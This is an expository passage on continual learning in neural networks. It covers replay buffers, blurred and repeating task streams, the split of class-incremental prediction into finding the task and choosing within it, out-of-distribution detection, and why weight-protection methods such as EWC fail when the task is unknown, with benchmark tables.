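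When data arrives without task boundaries, the case for storing exemplars is stronger than for methods that need to know when a task ends. Reservoir sampling can choose which examples to store using only a count of those seen so far. With a buffer of 500, the 10,000th example is stored with a probability of 500/10,000, or 5%, and replaces an exemplar chosen at random.

Task boundaries also affect measured forgetting, even when the learner ignores them. In *Temporal Taskification in Streaming Continual Learning*, Filat, Hussain and colleagues (2026) split the same 40 weeks of traffic records from a Czech internet provider into tasks of 9, 30 or 44 days, keeping the model and training budget the same. Prediction error, forgetting and the effect of later tasks on earlier ones all changed substantially with task length. The nine-day split was the most sensitive to small shifts in the boundaries.

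Korte and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulation where a small network had to imitate a "teacher" network whose weights moved along a fixed path. They divided the path into 5, 10 or 50 tasks without changing the total amount of training. When they used more tasks, the network did worse on the parts of the path least like the path's end and better on the parts most like it. Reversing the order of the tasks reversed this pattern, and shuffling them removed it.

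### Classes that overlap

If neighboring tasks share classes, the stream supplies some of the old examples that a buffer would provide. If an old task's weight falls to 0.05 instead of zero, a batch of 128 images contains about six from that task, and the network can learn to distinguish them from the new images in the same batch. This weakens the case for storing exemplars, at least for classes that continue to appear.

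In *Is Prompt Selection Necessary for Task-Free Online Continual Learning?*, Park, Lee and Lee (2026) tested learning on such a stream without storing earlier data. In their benchmark, Si-Blurry, some classes belong to only one task and others occur in several. They divided CIFAR-100 into five such tasks and showed the network each image once. They froze the backbone, a pre-trained vision transformer, and trained only the classifier and some prompts (extra vectors) in the backbone's layers.

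With one prompt per layer, the network finished at 82.38%. Many earlier methods select prompts to suit each input, but selection gave no advantage here. A version that selected from ten prompts in some layers reached 82.12%, and one that picked them at random reached 81.85%. The network therefore needed neither exemplars nor a new component for each task. The pre-training may explain much of this result, since Park and colleagues report that their full method also performs well when the tasks share no classes.

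*StrLoRA* (2026) objects that blurred benchmarks of this kind contain only classification tasks, whereas models that handle both images and text would in practice have to learn from a continuous mixture of skills.

The amount of replay needed also depends on how much the distribution changes. Korte and colleagues cite Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) on language models first trained on the Pile, a mostly English text collection. Continuing to train them on German web text required more replay to limit forgetting than continuing with another mostly English collection.

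### Classes that return

The third assumption, that data do not repeat, is probably the least realistic. A robot moving around a building sees the same chairs and doors repeatedly. Lesort and colleagues note that ruling out repetition makes it easier to see what a model has forgotten, but that this rule rarely holds outside benchmarks. Repetition differs from replay because the environment, rather than the learner, determines what comes back. *Is Class-Incremental Enough for Continual Learning?* (2021) describes earlier experiments in which a model saw the same objects again from new angles. Even a little repetition helped, and more repetition brought performance close to that of joint training.

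Hemati, Cossu and colleagues (2023), in *Class-Incremental Learning with Repetition*, built streams that range from class-incremental to domain-incremental. With ten digits and five steps, two digits per step gives ordinary Split MNIST. If all ten digits appear at every step, each time in new images, the stream is domain-incremental. With three to nine digits per step, some digits reappear in later steps. In tests with photographs, replay's advantage shrank as repetition increased, although most other methods needed a lot of repetition to catch up. Learning without Forgetting, which stores no examples, overtook replay on Tiny ImageNet.

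They also ran streams of 500 steps in which each class, after its first appearance, had a 20% chance of returning at each later step. Early in the stream, a plainly trained network's accuracy on a class dropped to zero as soon as the class was absent. Later, the network retained more and more. At step 100, its accuracy was about 25 percentage points below that of a network with replay, but by step 500 the gap had shrunk to 7 points. This fits the proof by Evron and colleagues about linear models that revisit their tasks.

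Exemplars are still useful for classes that rarely return. In one CIFAR-100 experiment with buffers of 2,000 exemplars, Hemati and colleagues made 90% of the classes reappear at every step and gave the other 10% only a one-in-ten chance of doing so.

| Buffer | Accuracy on classes absent from the last step | Accuracy on all classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 58.0% |
| Reservoir sampling | 11.4% | 57.7% |
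| Equal space for each class | 30.9% | 59.5% |
| More space for rare classes | 52.2% | 60.8% |

The best buffer raised overall accuracy by less than 3 points but raised accuracy on the absent classes by 47 points. Reservoir sampling improved accuracy on those classes only a little because it copies the stream's imbalance into the buffer.

Repetition can also change which kind of method works best. *Continual Learning in the Presence of Repetition* (Hemati, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 competition in which entrants trained on CIFAR-100 in 50 steps of 2,000 images, with classes returning at random, and could not store images. The winning team trained two new copies of the network at every step and combined their outputs at test time. This method reached 62.75% accuracy, close to the 65.12% of a single network trained on all the data at once. A single network with 2,000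 exemplars reached only 21.91%. On a stream of 20 tasks without repetition, the winning method fell to 24.30%, slightly below the 25.35% of replay.

Repetition made exemplars unnecessary here, but the winning system grew to 100 networks, so part of its advantage over a single network with replay comes from its size. The organizers suggest that separate networks benefit from repetition because each class appears alongside different classes at different steps. *NeuMoSync* (2026) describes repetition as rarely studied and includes a test in which one task returns every three tasks.

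### One pass over the data

Standard benchmarks let the network train on each task's data many times. In the Split MNIST experiments of 2022, the network trained on 2,000 batches of 128 images for each pair of digits. That is 256,000 draws from about 12,000 images, so it trained on each image about 21 times. In online continual learning, it trains on each example only once. Some researchers use "streaming" for the stricter case in which examples also arrive one at a time.

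A buffer is more useful when training is limited to a single pass, because stored examples help the network learn the current task as well as remember old ones. If every batch includes 10 exemplars from a buffer of 500, an image that stays there for 1,000 steps contributes to about 20 more updates. This matters most for a network that starts from scratch. A pre-trained backbone has much less left to learn, as shown by the 82% that Park and colleagues obtained in one pass. A limit on passes is different from a limit on computing time, since replay adds computation even when every new image arrives only once.

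### Late and incorrect labels

The last assumption often fails in object detection, where a model must locate and name the objects in a picture. Menezes, de Moura and colleagues (2022) explain in *Continual Object Detection* that early training pictures may contain objects that the model will learn to name only later. Until then, those objects have no labels and count as background. A street scene used to teach a detector about cars may also teach it that bicycles are background. When bicycles become a class, the correct label for the same part of the picture changes, which is real concept drift.

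Replaying the street scene with its original labels would then train the detector to ignore bicycles. If the picture is still available, someone can add the missing label, but this is impossible if only the network's weights remain. Labels that arrive late require storage even when the network has forgotten nothing. A bank may learn weeks later that a payment was fraudulent, and it can train on that example only if it kept the payment's details.

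## Class-incremental prediction as finding the task and choosing within it

A class-incremental model has to work out from the input alone what a task-incremental model receives as the task identity. Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning*, express the relation between the two settings as a product of probabilities:

P(class given x) = P(task given x) · P(class given x and the task)

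The second factor on the right is task-incremental learning. The first is the extra work in class-incremental learning.

The image again shows a 7, and task 4 contains the digits 6 and 7. Suppose a model gives task 4 a probability of 0.6 and, assuming the image comes from task 4, gives the digit 7 a probability of 0.9. The probability of 7 is then 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. The digit 6 gets 0.06, and the other eight digits share the remaining 0.4. Because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, the total loss is the sum of the losses from the two steps. Choosing within the task contributes −log 0.9 = 0.105, and finding the task contributes −log 0.6 = 0.511, which is 83% of the total loss of −log 0.54 = 0.616.

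The model can choose a class without first settling on a task by multiplying each task's probability by the probability of each class within it and picking the class with the largest product. Suppose task 4 has a probability of 0.5 and the digit 7 has a probability of 0.6 within it, which gives a product of 0.30. If the task with 0 and 1 has a probability of 0.4 and the digit 1 has a probability of 0.95 within it, the product is 0.38. The model should then predict 1, even though task 4 is the most likely task.

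Any classifier that outputs class probabilities contains both factors, even if it wasn't designed around tasks. With a single shared head, adding the probabilities of classes 6 and 7 gives the probability of task 4, and dividing each by that sum gives the probabilities within the task. The analysis therefore applies to replay and regularization methods as much as to networks with separate heads.

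### Bounds on the loss

Let H(class) be the class-incremental loss on an input, H(task) the loss from finding the task and H(within) the loss from choosing within the correct task. Kim and colleagues prove bounds in both directions:

- If H(within) ≤ ε and H(task) ≤ δ, then H(class) ≤ ε + δ.
- If H(class) ≤ η, the model implies a within-task predictor and a task predictor whose losses are each at most η.

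The first bound follows from the sum in the example. The second holds because a product of two probabilities can't be larger than either of them. If a model assigns the correct class a probability of 0.54, it must assign at least 0.54 to that class's task and at least 0.54 to the class within that task.

They then relate finding the task to out-of-distribution detection, which means recognizing inputs unlike those a model was trained on. Each task k has a detector that outputs a probability p(k) that the input belongs to the task. The detector's loss, H(detect, k), is −log p(k) for the task's own inputs and −log(1 − p(k)) for foreign ones. Two more bounds hold:

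- If H(task) ≤ δ, the task probabilities can serve as detectors, and each has a loss of at most δ.
- If H(detect, k) ≤ δ(k) for every task, dividing each p(k) by the sum of them all gives task probabilities with H(task) ≤ e^δ(c) · Σ (1 − e^−δ(k)), where c is the correct task and the sum covers all tasks.

The last bound shrinks to zero as the detectors improve, but it grows with the number of tasks. Suppose each detector gives the right answer a probability of 0.95. With ten tasks, the correct detector may output 0.95 and the other nine 0.05 each, so the correct task gets 0.95/1.40, or 68%. With a hundred tasks, it gets 0.95/5.90, or 16%, and the loss rises from 0.39 to 1.83. The theorems limit the loss, which is only loosely related to accuracy. The correct task still has the highest probability in both cases, so the model's answer could be right in both.

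### What "necessary and sufficient" means here

Kim and colleagues conclude that good within-task prediction and good detection of inputs from outside the task are necessary and sufficient for good class-incremental learning. "Sufficient" means that a model with small losses on both parts has a small total loss. "Necessary" means that anyone with a good class-incremental model can derive good versions of both parts from its outputs. Both claims are about a finished model, so they hold whether it was trained jointly or task by task.

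Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their theory shows what a final model must achieve but not how to achieve it. The theory doesn't imply that a system needs a separate detection component, exemplars or a growing network. It also doesn't imply that a network can learn good detection from one task's data at a time.

The theorems also assume that no input belongs to two classes, whether in the same task or different ones. The digit that could be a 1 or a 7 breaks this assumption. The best possible model gives each of the two tasks a probability of 0.5, for an average loss of 0.69. The product formula still holds for such an image, because it requires only that each *class* belong to a single task.

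Tasks sometimes share classes. If the first dataset contains dogs, cats and tigers and the second contains dogs, computers and cars, Kim and colleagues treat the dogs in the second dataset as late-arriving training data for the first task. This doesn't work for domain-incremental learning, where every task has every class. If those classes are "even" and "odd", for example, the probability of "even" is a sum over all tasks, and a model can predict "even" correctly while identifying the wrong task.

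### Adding a detector to a task-incremental method

The decomposition suggests taking a task-incremental method that hardly forgets and replacing each task's classifier with one that also detects inputs from outside the task. Kim and colleagues tried this with two such methods, HAT and SupSup. HAT marks the units each task needs and blocks later changes to the weights between them. SupSup is the mask method from *Supermasks in Superposition*.

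The detector, CSI, trains on the task's images and on rotated copies of them, which stand in for images from outside the task. It learns to place images of the same class close together in feature space and the rotated copies farther away. At test time, the system, which stores no exemplars, compares the outputs of all the tasks and picks the class with the highest score.

The table shows their results on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks. DER++, the best replay method in the comparison, had a buffer of 2,000 exemplars. The detection score is the percent chance that a task's model scores a random image from its own task higher than a random one from another task, so guessing gives 50.

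| Method | Detection score | Accuracy, task known | Accuracy, task unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAT | 77.7 | 84.0% | 41.1% |
| HAT + CSI | 84.5 | 92.0% | 63.3% |
| SupSup | 79.2 | 87.9% | 44.6% |
| SupSup + CSI | 86.8 | 93.0% | 65.1% |
| DER++ | 86.0 | 84.0% | 53.7% |

An answer that is right among all 100 classes is also right within its task, so dividing the last column by the one before it shows how often the model chose the right task when its choice within that task was right. This share was 49% for HAT and 69% for HAT with CSI. Even with CSI, accuracy was almost 29 points lower when the model was not given the task.

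The comparison with DER++ is not fully controlled. CSI uses heavier data augmentation and combines several predictions, which partly explains why it also raised accuracy when the task was known. The replay methods didn't have these advantages because CSI is hard to add to them.

Applying ODIN, which adjusts a network's scores and inputs after training, is a better test of the theory. ODIN raised DER++'s detection score by 2.2 points and its accuracy by 1.6. The two measures also rose or fell together for most other methods. The exception was Learning without Forgetting, whose detection score fell by 1.2 points while its accuracy rose by 6.6. Its scores had strongly favored recent tasks, and ODIN happened to reduce that bias. The detection score doesn't capture this bias because it is computed for one task's model at a time, without checking whether different tasks' scores are on the same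 scale. When Kim and colleagues used stored exemplars to fit two scaling numbers per task, HAT + CSI improved from 63.3% to 65.2%.

The recipe doesn't always win. On Split MNIST, SupSup + CSI reached only 80.7%, compared with 95.3% for DER++.

### Whether class-incremental learning is learnable

The 2022 theorems do not show whether training on one task after another can produce a good model. Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Learnability and Algorithm for Continual Learning*, call class-incremental learning learnable if there is an algorithm that works for any set of tasks with non-overlapping inputs, meaning that its expected error approaches the best achievable error as the amount of data grows.

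They first prove that learning each task well when it arrives is not enough. They start with a model that classifies every task correctly, squeeze each of its scores into the range from 0 to 1, and add the task's number. Every class in task 4 now scores between 4 and 5, and every class in task 5 between 5 and 6. The ranking of the classes within each task hasn't changed, so the model is still perfect on the newest task, but it gets every image from earlier tasks wrong, however much data it is trained on.

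The result changes if each task's model must also reject inputs from other tasks. The proof builds a classifier that applies the tasks' models in order and uses the class predicted by the first one that accepts the input. This classifier can be wrong only if at least one of the models it applied was wrong, so its error is at most the sum of their errors. For T equally common tasks, the error bound is T times the bound for one task, so ten models with errors of at most 1% each give a bound of 10%.

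The proof needs several assumptions:

- Learning a new task doesn't damage the models of earlier tasks.
- Detection of foreign inputs is itself learnable.
- Inputs from different tasks don't overlap.
- The network is flexible enough to represent a perfect solution.
- All of a task's data are available when the task is learned, so the result doesn't cover blurred streams.

Methods such as HAT come close to meeting the first assumption. The second is much harder to meet, because a detector must reject kinds of images it has never seen. Kim and colleagues rely on a proof by Fang and colleagues (2022) that this is possible under a compatibility condition. Their result therefore shifts the difficulty of class-incremental learning to detection, and it applies only where detection can be learned.

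Exemplars play only a minor part in the proof. Without them, the classifier depends on the order of the tasks. Treating stored data from old tasks as foreign examples removes this dependence, but the bound is still T times larger when the tasks are equally common.

Kim and colleagues used exemplars this way in a method called ROW. Each task has one head that chooses among its classes and another that learns to reject exemplars from other tasks. After every task, ROW retrains all the rejecting heads on the buffer, because the early ones were trained on images from few other tasks. With a pre-trained transformer, ROW averaged 73.72% over five benchmarks drawn from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. MORE, an earlier method of the same type, averaged 71.59%, and DER++ averaged 66.89%. Halving the buffers lowered ROW's average by 1.0 point and DER++'s by 4.7. ROW needs fewer exemplars because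 HAT already prevents forgetting, and the exemplars only have to represent images from other tasks.

### Comparing a task with its alternatives

Ordinary detectors measure how typical an input is of one task. Lin, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *Class Incremental Learning via Likelihood Ratio Based Task Prediction*, argue that this is the wrong measure when the other tasks are known, and illustrate the point with two bell curves. Values from task A have mean 0 and variance 1, while values from all other tasks have mean 0 and variance 0.01. The value 0 is more typical of task A than the value 1, with densities of about 0.40 and 0.24. But the other tasks have a density of about 4.0 at 0 and almost zero at 1, so the value 0 is ten times more likely under the other tasks, and the value 1 almost certainly comes from task A.

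The best score for deciding whether an input belongs to a task is the likelihood ratio, which is the input's density under that task divided by its density under all the others. The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that no other test rejects more inputs from other tasks while wrongly rejecting the same share of the task's own inputs. This guarantee requires the true densities, which are unknown for images.

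Lin and colleagues' method, TPL, estimates them from a network's features. It measures how close an input is to the task's class averages, allowing for the features' normal variation, and how far it is from the nearest exemplars of other tasks. It then combines the result with the highest class score in the task's head. As in ROW, HAT protects the old weights, and exemplars also serve as an extra "other" class during training.

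On the same five benchmarks, TPL averaged 76.21%, compared with 73.72% for ROW and 81.27% for joint training. When given the task, TPL reached 92.98%. Joint training also falls well short of that figure, so much of the gap probably comes from choosing among more classes rather than from learning them in sequence. Halving the buffers lowered TPL's average only to 75.56%.

Without pre-training, TPL averaged 57.5%. DER, which adds a new backbone for each task and is unrelated to DER++, averaged 54.2% but scored higher than TPL on both CIFAR-100 benchmarks.

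Lin and colleagues also tested 20 existing detectors with HAT. Twelve of them change only how the system computes its detection score after training, so they shared the same trained networks and the same 92.98% accuracy when the task was known. When the task was unknown, their average accuracy ranged from 40.5% to 72.1%. This is the strongest evidence that task-finding can determine class-incremental accuracy, because only the detection score differed.

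### Finding the task without exemplars

The best of those twelve detectors, ViM, needs no exemplars, yet its 72.1% is slightly above MORE's average and within two points of ROW's. Gupta, Angioni and colleagues (2025) tested whether exemplars are needed in *Buffer-free Class-Incremental Learning with Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They started from MORE, which trains each task's head to reject exemplars from other tasks and then updates the older heads to reject newer tasks. Their version, BUILD, keeps the architecture but trains each head only on its own task and uses a score computed after training for detection. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, they found BUILD comparable to or better than the methods with buffers, and less sensitive than MORE to the choice of score.

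A method that stores no exemplars can still use about as much memory as one that does. One common detection score uses a matrix describing how a task's features vary together. Lin and colleagues' network has 384 features, so each task's matrix has 384 × 384 = 147,456 numbers and takes about 590,000 bytes at four bytes per number. An uncompressed CIFAR image takes 3,072 bytes, so each matrix takes as much space as 192 images. For ten tasks, the matrices take 5.9 million bytes, while a buffer of 2,000 images takes 6.1 million. Storing matrices does avoid keeping anyone's pictures, which matters for medical or financial data.

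Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Conditioned Task Routing for Class-Incremental Learning*, studied networks that adapt a pre-trained backbone with small weight updates for each task. Giving the final model the task identity corrected around 80% of its errors on average. Some of this improvement would occur even without sequential training, since the task identity also removed 58% of the errors in van de Ven and colleagues' joint training on CIFAR-100.

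When Xu and colleagues standardized every head's highest score, accuracy changed by less than one point on each of five datasets, so differences in scale between the heads were not the main problem. They then developed a correction called FDC, which compares the input's features with stored statistics for each task. For each task, FDC finds the few directions in feature space that explain most of the variation among the training images. If a large share of the input's squared length, measured from the task's average, lies outside those directions, the input probably doesn't belong to that task. For example, if the main direction is the first axis and the input's features relative to the average are (3, 4), then 16/25 or 64% of the squared length lies outside it.

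FDC lowers a task's score when this share is more typical of foreign images, and raises it when the input resembles one of the task's classes. It also makes the task's head depend less on features outside the main directions. To learn what foreign images look like, it compares each new task's training images with the statistics of earlier tasks, so it needs neither exemplars nor further training of the network. Xu and colleagues added FDC to eight methods on five datasets. When they chose the best set of corrections for each method, accuracy rose in all 40 combinations, by 4.39 points on average. It rose in 35 of the 40 when they used every correction.

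### Inputs from no learned task

The theorems only require a detector to reject inputs from the other tasks the model has already learned. A bird app will also receive photographs of species it hasn't learned yet. *Open-World Continual Learning* (Kim, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) extends the theory to this case by adding an imaginary task for everything unknown. Its weight is the product of the probabilities that each detector rejects the input. If three detectors output 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, that product is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.648. The three outputs add up to 0.4, so the chance that the input is unknown is 0.648 / (0.648 + 0.4), or 62%. Without the imaginary task, the second task would have received 50%, even though its own detector gave the input only a 20% chance of belonging to it.

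More recent work tests this ability as the set of known classes grows. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Continual Learning* (2026) uses each new task's test images as unknown inputs just before the model learns that task, so a sequence of ten tasks gives nine detection tests. The model should reject these images in one test and recognize them in the next. *TOOD* (2026) finds that detection gets worse over such a sequence, especially when the scale of the network's scores drifts, and recovers some of the loss by recalibrating the detection scores.

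## Why protecting old weights does not separate classes learned apart

Several of the detectors above build on HAT, which keeps old weights from changing while the detector identifies the task. Regularization methods use only protection, training on the new task's data with a penalty for changing old weights or old outputs. They need no exemplars, and the network grows only by the outputs for new classes. If they worked in class-incremental learning, neither stored data nor growing networks would be necessary.

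### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC). After training on task A, EWC saves the weights θ* and estimates how much each one matters to the task. It then trains on task B with this loss:

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σ (λ/2) · F(i) · (θ(i) − θ*(i))², summed over all weights i

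L_B is the ordinary loss on task B, F(i) is the importance of weight i, and λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. Each term of the sum pulls a weight back toward its old value, and the pull is stronger for more important weights.

The formula comes from Bayes' rule. The probability of the weights given both datasets is proportional to the probability of B's data given the weights, times the probability of the weights given A's data. The second factor contains all the information about task A, but it is too complicated to compute. EWC replaces it with a bell curve around θ*, whose logarithm is quadratic, like the penalty. F(i) determines how narrow the curve is for weight i. It is a diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix, which is the average squared derivative of the log-probability of a label with respect to that weight. Near a minimum, it approximates how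 sharply the loss curves upward as the weight moves.

Using only the diagonal treats the weights as independent, which can keep EWC from finding weights that solve both tasks. In the two-weight example, training on task A ended at (0.5, 0.5), and both weights have an importance of 1. Task B depends only on the first weight. If the penalty and B's squared error count equally, EWC stops at (−0.25, 0.5), where it predicts 0.25 instead of 1 on A and −0.25 instead of −1 on B. The full matrix also captures that A's output stays the same if one weight rises as much as the other falls. With that penalty, training reaches (−1, 2), which solves both tasks. But the network that van de Ven and colleagues used on Split MNIST has 478,410 weights, so its full matrix would have about 229 billion entries.

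Even the diagonal version of EWC needs two extra numbers per weight. This stays the same however many tasks there are, because the penalties for old tasks can be merged into one. For the same network, that is 3.8 million bytes at four bytes per number. A buffer of 100 exemplars for each of the ten digits takes 0.78 million bytes, so EWC doesn't save space here, though it avoids keeping old images.

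Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on Permuted MNIST, where it learned a long series of shuffles with only a modest rise in errors. An equally strong penalty on every weight protected the first shuffle fairly well but left the network too little freedom to learn the next. They also trained a game-playing network on ten Atari games in turn. On a scale where 10 means at least human level at every game, ordinary training never got above 1, whereas the network with EWC learned several games. That system had extra help, including a component that inferred which game was on, a short-term replay buffer for each game and a few weights specific to each game. A 2025 replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues, also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, confirmed that EWC greatly reduces forgetting on Permuted MNIST and on rotated digits, though it makes the network slightly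 worse at learning new tasks. In both benchmarks, all tasks have the same ten classes.

### Synaptic intelligence and Learning without Forgetting

*Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence* (Zenke, Poole and Ganguli, 2017) introduces synaptic intelligence (SI), which estimates each weight's importance during training instead of afterward. At every step, SI multiplies the weight's change by the negative of the loss gradient for that weight, which gives roughly how much the change lowered the loss. It adds up these amounts over the task and divides the total by the squared distance the weight has moved, plus a small constant that prevents division by zero. The result replaces F(i) in a penalty like EWC's.

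In the two-weight example, training on task A lowers the squared error from 1 to 0. Each weight accounts for 0.5 of that drop and moves by 0.5, so its importance is its share of the drop divided by its squared movement, 0.5/0.25 = 2. The penalty for moving both weights back to zero is then 2 × 0.25 + 2 × 0.25 = 1, which equals the loss at the start. SI therefore approximates the old loss with a quadratic function that has the same minimum and the same total drop. Unlike EWC, it doesn't need an extra pass over the data after each task.

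Zenke and colleagues reported that SI kept accuracy on earlier digit pairs in Split MNIST almost intact. This result is task-incremental, because they gave each pair its own head to avoid interference between digits at the output.

*Learning without Forgetting* (LwF; Li and Hoiem, 2016) protects the network's outputs while letting its weights change. The method runs each new image through the old network and records the probabilities for the old classes. It then adds outputs for the new classes and trains only those at first. Finally, it trains the whole network to label the new images correctly while reproducing the recorded probabilities for the old classes.

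LwF softens the probabilities before comparing the network's answers with the recorded ones. It takes the square root of each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1, so 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.75 and 0.25. This gives more influence to small probabilities, which carry information about which classes look alike. Li and Hoiem acknowledge that images from the new task may be a poor sample of the old task's images. For example, a network can keep its old answers on the new task's pictures of cows even though its answers on the old task's pictures of cats have changed.

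### The missing comparison

Lesort, Stoian and Filliat (2019), in *Regularization Shortcomings for Continual Learning*, argue that even perfect protection doesn't solve class-incremental learning. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A correct classifier must give every image a higher score for its own class than for any other class, including classes from other tasks.
2. While the network learns task one, it can compare only the classes in task one. The outputs for later classes don't exist yet.
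3. A regularization method can, at best, preserve those comparisons perfectly.
4. While the network learns task two, the images from task one are gone. It can't check what score an old image would get for a new class, so it can't correct a score that is too high.
5. Nothing in training therefore ensures that old images score higher for their own classes than for new ones.

The problem appears even with four classes of one image each. Suppose the backbone produces two features for each image: A is at (−1, 1), B at (1, 1), C at (−1, −1) and D at (1, −1). Task one separates A from B, which differ only in the first feature. Gradient descent starting from zero finds weight vectors such as (−1, 0) for A and (1, 0) for B. Task two separates C from D, which also differ only in the first feature, and ends with (−1, 0) for C and (1, 0) for D. Assume a perfect penalty keeps the vectors for A and B unchanged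 during task two.

The image of A now scores 1 for A, −1 for B, 1 for C and −1 for D. If the model is given the task, it compares only A with B and classifies the image correctly. The same holds for the other three images, so accuracy is 100%. Without the task, the top score is a tie between A and C or between B and D, so the model has to pick at random and accuracy is 50%. Training longer on task two might stretch that task's vectors to (−2, 0) and (2, 0). The model would then get C and D right and A and B wrong, so accuracy would still be 50%.

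The network fails here even though it has forgotten nothing. The features are sufficient, since the vectors (−1, 1), (1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1) would classify all four images correctly. But the second feature never varies within a task, so using it doesn't help the network separate the classes in either task. In terms of the decomposition, the penalty preserves the choice between classes within each task but doesn't help identify the task.

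The example trains each pair of outputs separately, but protecting old weights can also fail in a single shared head. There, training on images of C and D does teach the network that they are not A or B, but no image of A is present to teach it that A is not C. Suppose each class also has a bias, a constant added to its score, and the outputs for A and B stay frozen. Every step on task two then raises C's score on the image of A, while A's own score stays at 1, so C's score eventually exceeds A's. Without biases, the network happens to classify all four images correctly after a few steps, because the old images lie exactly opposite the new ones in the second feature. Protecting old weights can therefore succeed by luck, but it can't guarantee success.

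Features learned one task at a time can likewise fail to separate classes from different tasks. Lesort and colleagues give the example of a network that first learns to tell white cats from black cats, then white dogs from black dogs. Color is enough for both tasks, so the backbone may never learn the shapes that distinguish a white cat from a white dog.

De Haan, Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning through Control Minimization*, explain why a better penalty doesn't fix the shared head. They split the gradient from each new image into a part that teaches the new class and a part that pushes down the outputs of old classes. The push differs from image to image, but the gradient of the penalty depends only on the current weights, so it can offset only the average push. They tested this on two tasks from Split MNIST, using a network small enough to compute the full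 Fisher matrix. Even with the full matrix, the loss over all classes fell at first and then rose. Better curvature estimates would have fixed the two-weight example, but they don't provide the missing comparison between classes learned apart.

### The 2022 comparison

Van de Ven and colleagues tested these methods alongside many others under nearly equal conditions. Most methods used the same base network for each dataset. For Split MNIST, it had two hidden layers of 400 units. For Split CIFAR-100, it had five convolutional layers, trained on CIFAR-10 and then frozen, followed by two layers of 2,000 units. Each task had its own head in the task-incremental test, while all classes shared one head in the class-incremental test. They chose the penalty strengths by a systematic search and averaged the results over 20 runs for Split MNIST and ten for Split CIFAR-100.

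Methods with a buffer could keep 100 exemplars per class, about one in 60 training images for the digits and one in five for CIFAR-100. Plain replay combined each batch of new images with an equal number from the buffer. FROMP penalizes changes to the network's outputs on stored images, and A-GEM uses its exemplars only to block updates that would raise the loss on them. iCaRL classifies an image by comparing its features with averages of the exemplars' features. Generative replay trains on imitations of old images that a second network generates, and brain-inspired replay can imitate features instead. The generative classifier learns a separate model of each class.

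The table shows final accuracy in percent. A dash means that the researchers did not report a result for that combination.

| Method | MNIST, task known | MNIST, all classes | CIFAR-100, task known | CIFAR-100, all classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential training | 84.32 | 19.89 | 61.43 | 7.71 |
| EWC | 99.06 | 20.64 | 76.34 | 8.24 |
| SI | 99.20 | 21.20 | 74.84 | 8.10 |
| LwF | 99.60 | 21.89 | 78.59 | 25.57 |
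| FROMP | 99.12 | 77.38 | – | – |
| A-GEM | 98.54 | 65.10 | 73.30 | 20.38 |
| Plain replay | 98.98 | 88.79 | 76.43 | 37.57 |
| iCaRL | – | 92.49 | – | 37.83 |
| Generative replay | 99.50 | 90.35 | 71.40 | 9.67 |
| Brain-inspired replay | 99.61 | 94.41 | 79.14 | 25.81 |
| Generative classifier | – | 93.82 | – | 46.83 |
| Context-dependent gating | 99.10 | – | 69.86 | – |
| Separate networks | 99.57 | – | 76.83 | – |
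| Joint training | 99.67 | 98.17 | 78.78 | 49.78 |

When the task is known, EWC and plain replay score almost the same on both benchmarks. When it is not known, EWC scores less than one point higher than doing nothing, while replay scores far higher than either.

Joint training, which learns all the classes together, shows how much accuracy drops simply because choosing among all classes is harder than choosing within one task. On CIFAR-100, joint training loses 29 points from this change and EWC loses 68, so roughly 39 of EWC's 68 points come from learning the tasks in sequence. Replay loses 39 points, only about 10 more than joint training. On Split MNIST, joint training loses only 1.5 points, but EWC loses 78, almost all of it because the network learned the digits in separate tasks.

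Those points are lost mostly because the network's scores are not comparable across tasks, so calling the loss "forgetting" would be misleading. When the task is known, EWC's accuracy on CIFAR-100 is only 2.4 points below joint training, so the network has kept most of what it needs to tell classes apart within each task.

EWC's good task-incremental results are also less impressive when compared with the "separate networks" entry, which divides roughly the same number of weights among small networks, one for each task. On Split MNIST, each small network has two hidden layers of 100 units, and the five together have 444,010 weights, slightly fewer than the shared network. On CIFAR-100, the separate networks reached 76.83%, slightly above EWC's 76.34%. Of the other sequential methods, only LwF and brain-inspired replay did better than the separate networks.

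EWC also did poorly on the domain-incremental version of Split MNIST, with 63.03% accuracy compared with 60.13% for sequential training and 93.75% for replay. In that version, the network doesn't have to identify the task, but it still has to learn to give different digits the same label.

Lesort and colleagues had found the same difference between known and unknown tasks on three datasets learned in turn: digits, items of clothing and Japanese characters. EWC and two related methods clearly beat ordinary training when the network was told the task, but did little better than it when the network had to choose among all 30 classes. Replay with 100 exemplars per class worked well in both cases.

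### Good features, preserved outputs and comparison at test time

Even with good features, EWC barely improves on plain sequential training when the task is unknown. De Haan and colleagues froze a pre-trained backbone and trained only two small layers on top, using the ten classes of CIFAR-10 split into five pairs. Joint training reached 92.2% over all ten classes, so the features were good enough to separate them. EWC reached 95.5% with the task known, but without it EWC reached 20.9% and plain sequential training 19.6%. DER++, with only 200 exemplars in total, reached 62.3%.

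The same researchers got further without replay by changing how the network learns. Their method, Equilibrium Fisher Control, turns EWC's penalty into a signal for each neuron that depends on the current image. This signal competes with the learning signal until the network's activity settles, and the weights change only after that. The method can therefore filter out interference from a particular image before it reaches the weights, which a fixed penalty can't do. It scored 50.2% on the CIFAR-10 test and 51.4% on Split MNIST, where EWC scored 19.8%. It is well behind DER++, which reached 71.1% on Split MNIST, and running the network to equilibrium at every step makes it too slow for large networks. But it shows that a method that stores only old weights and their importance doesn't have to fail almost completely, as EWC does.

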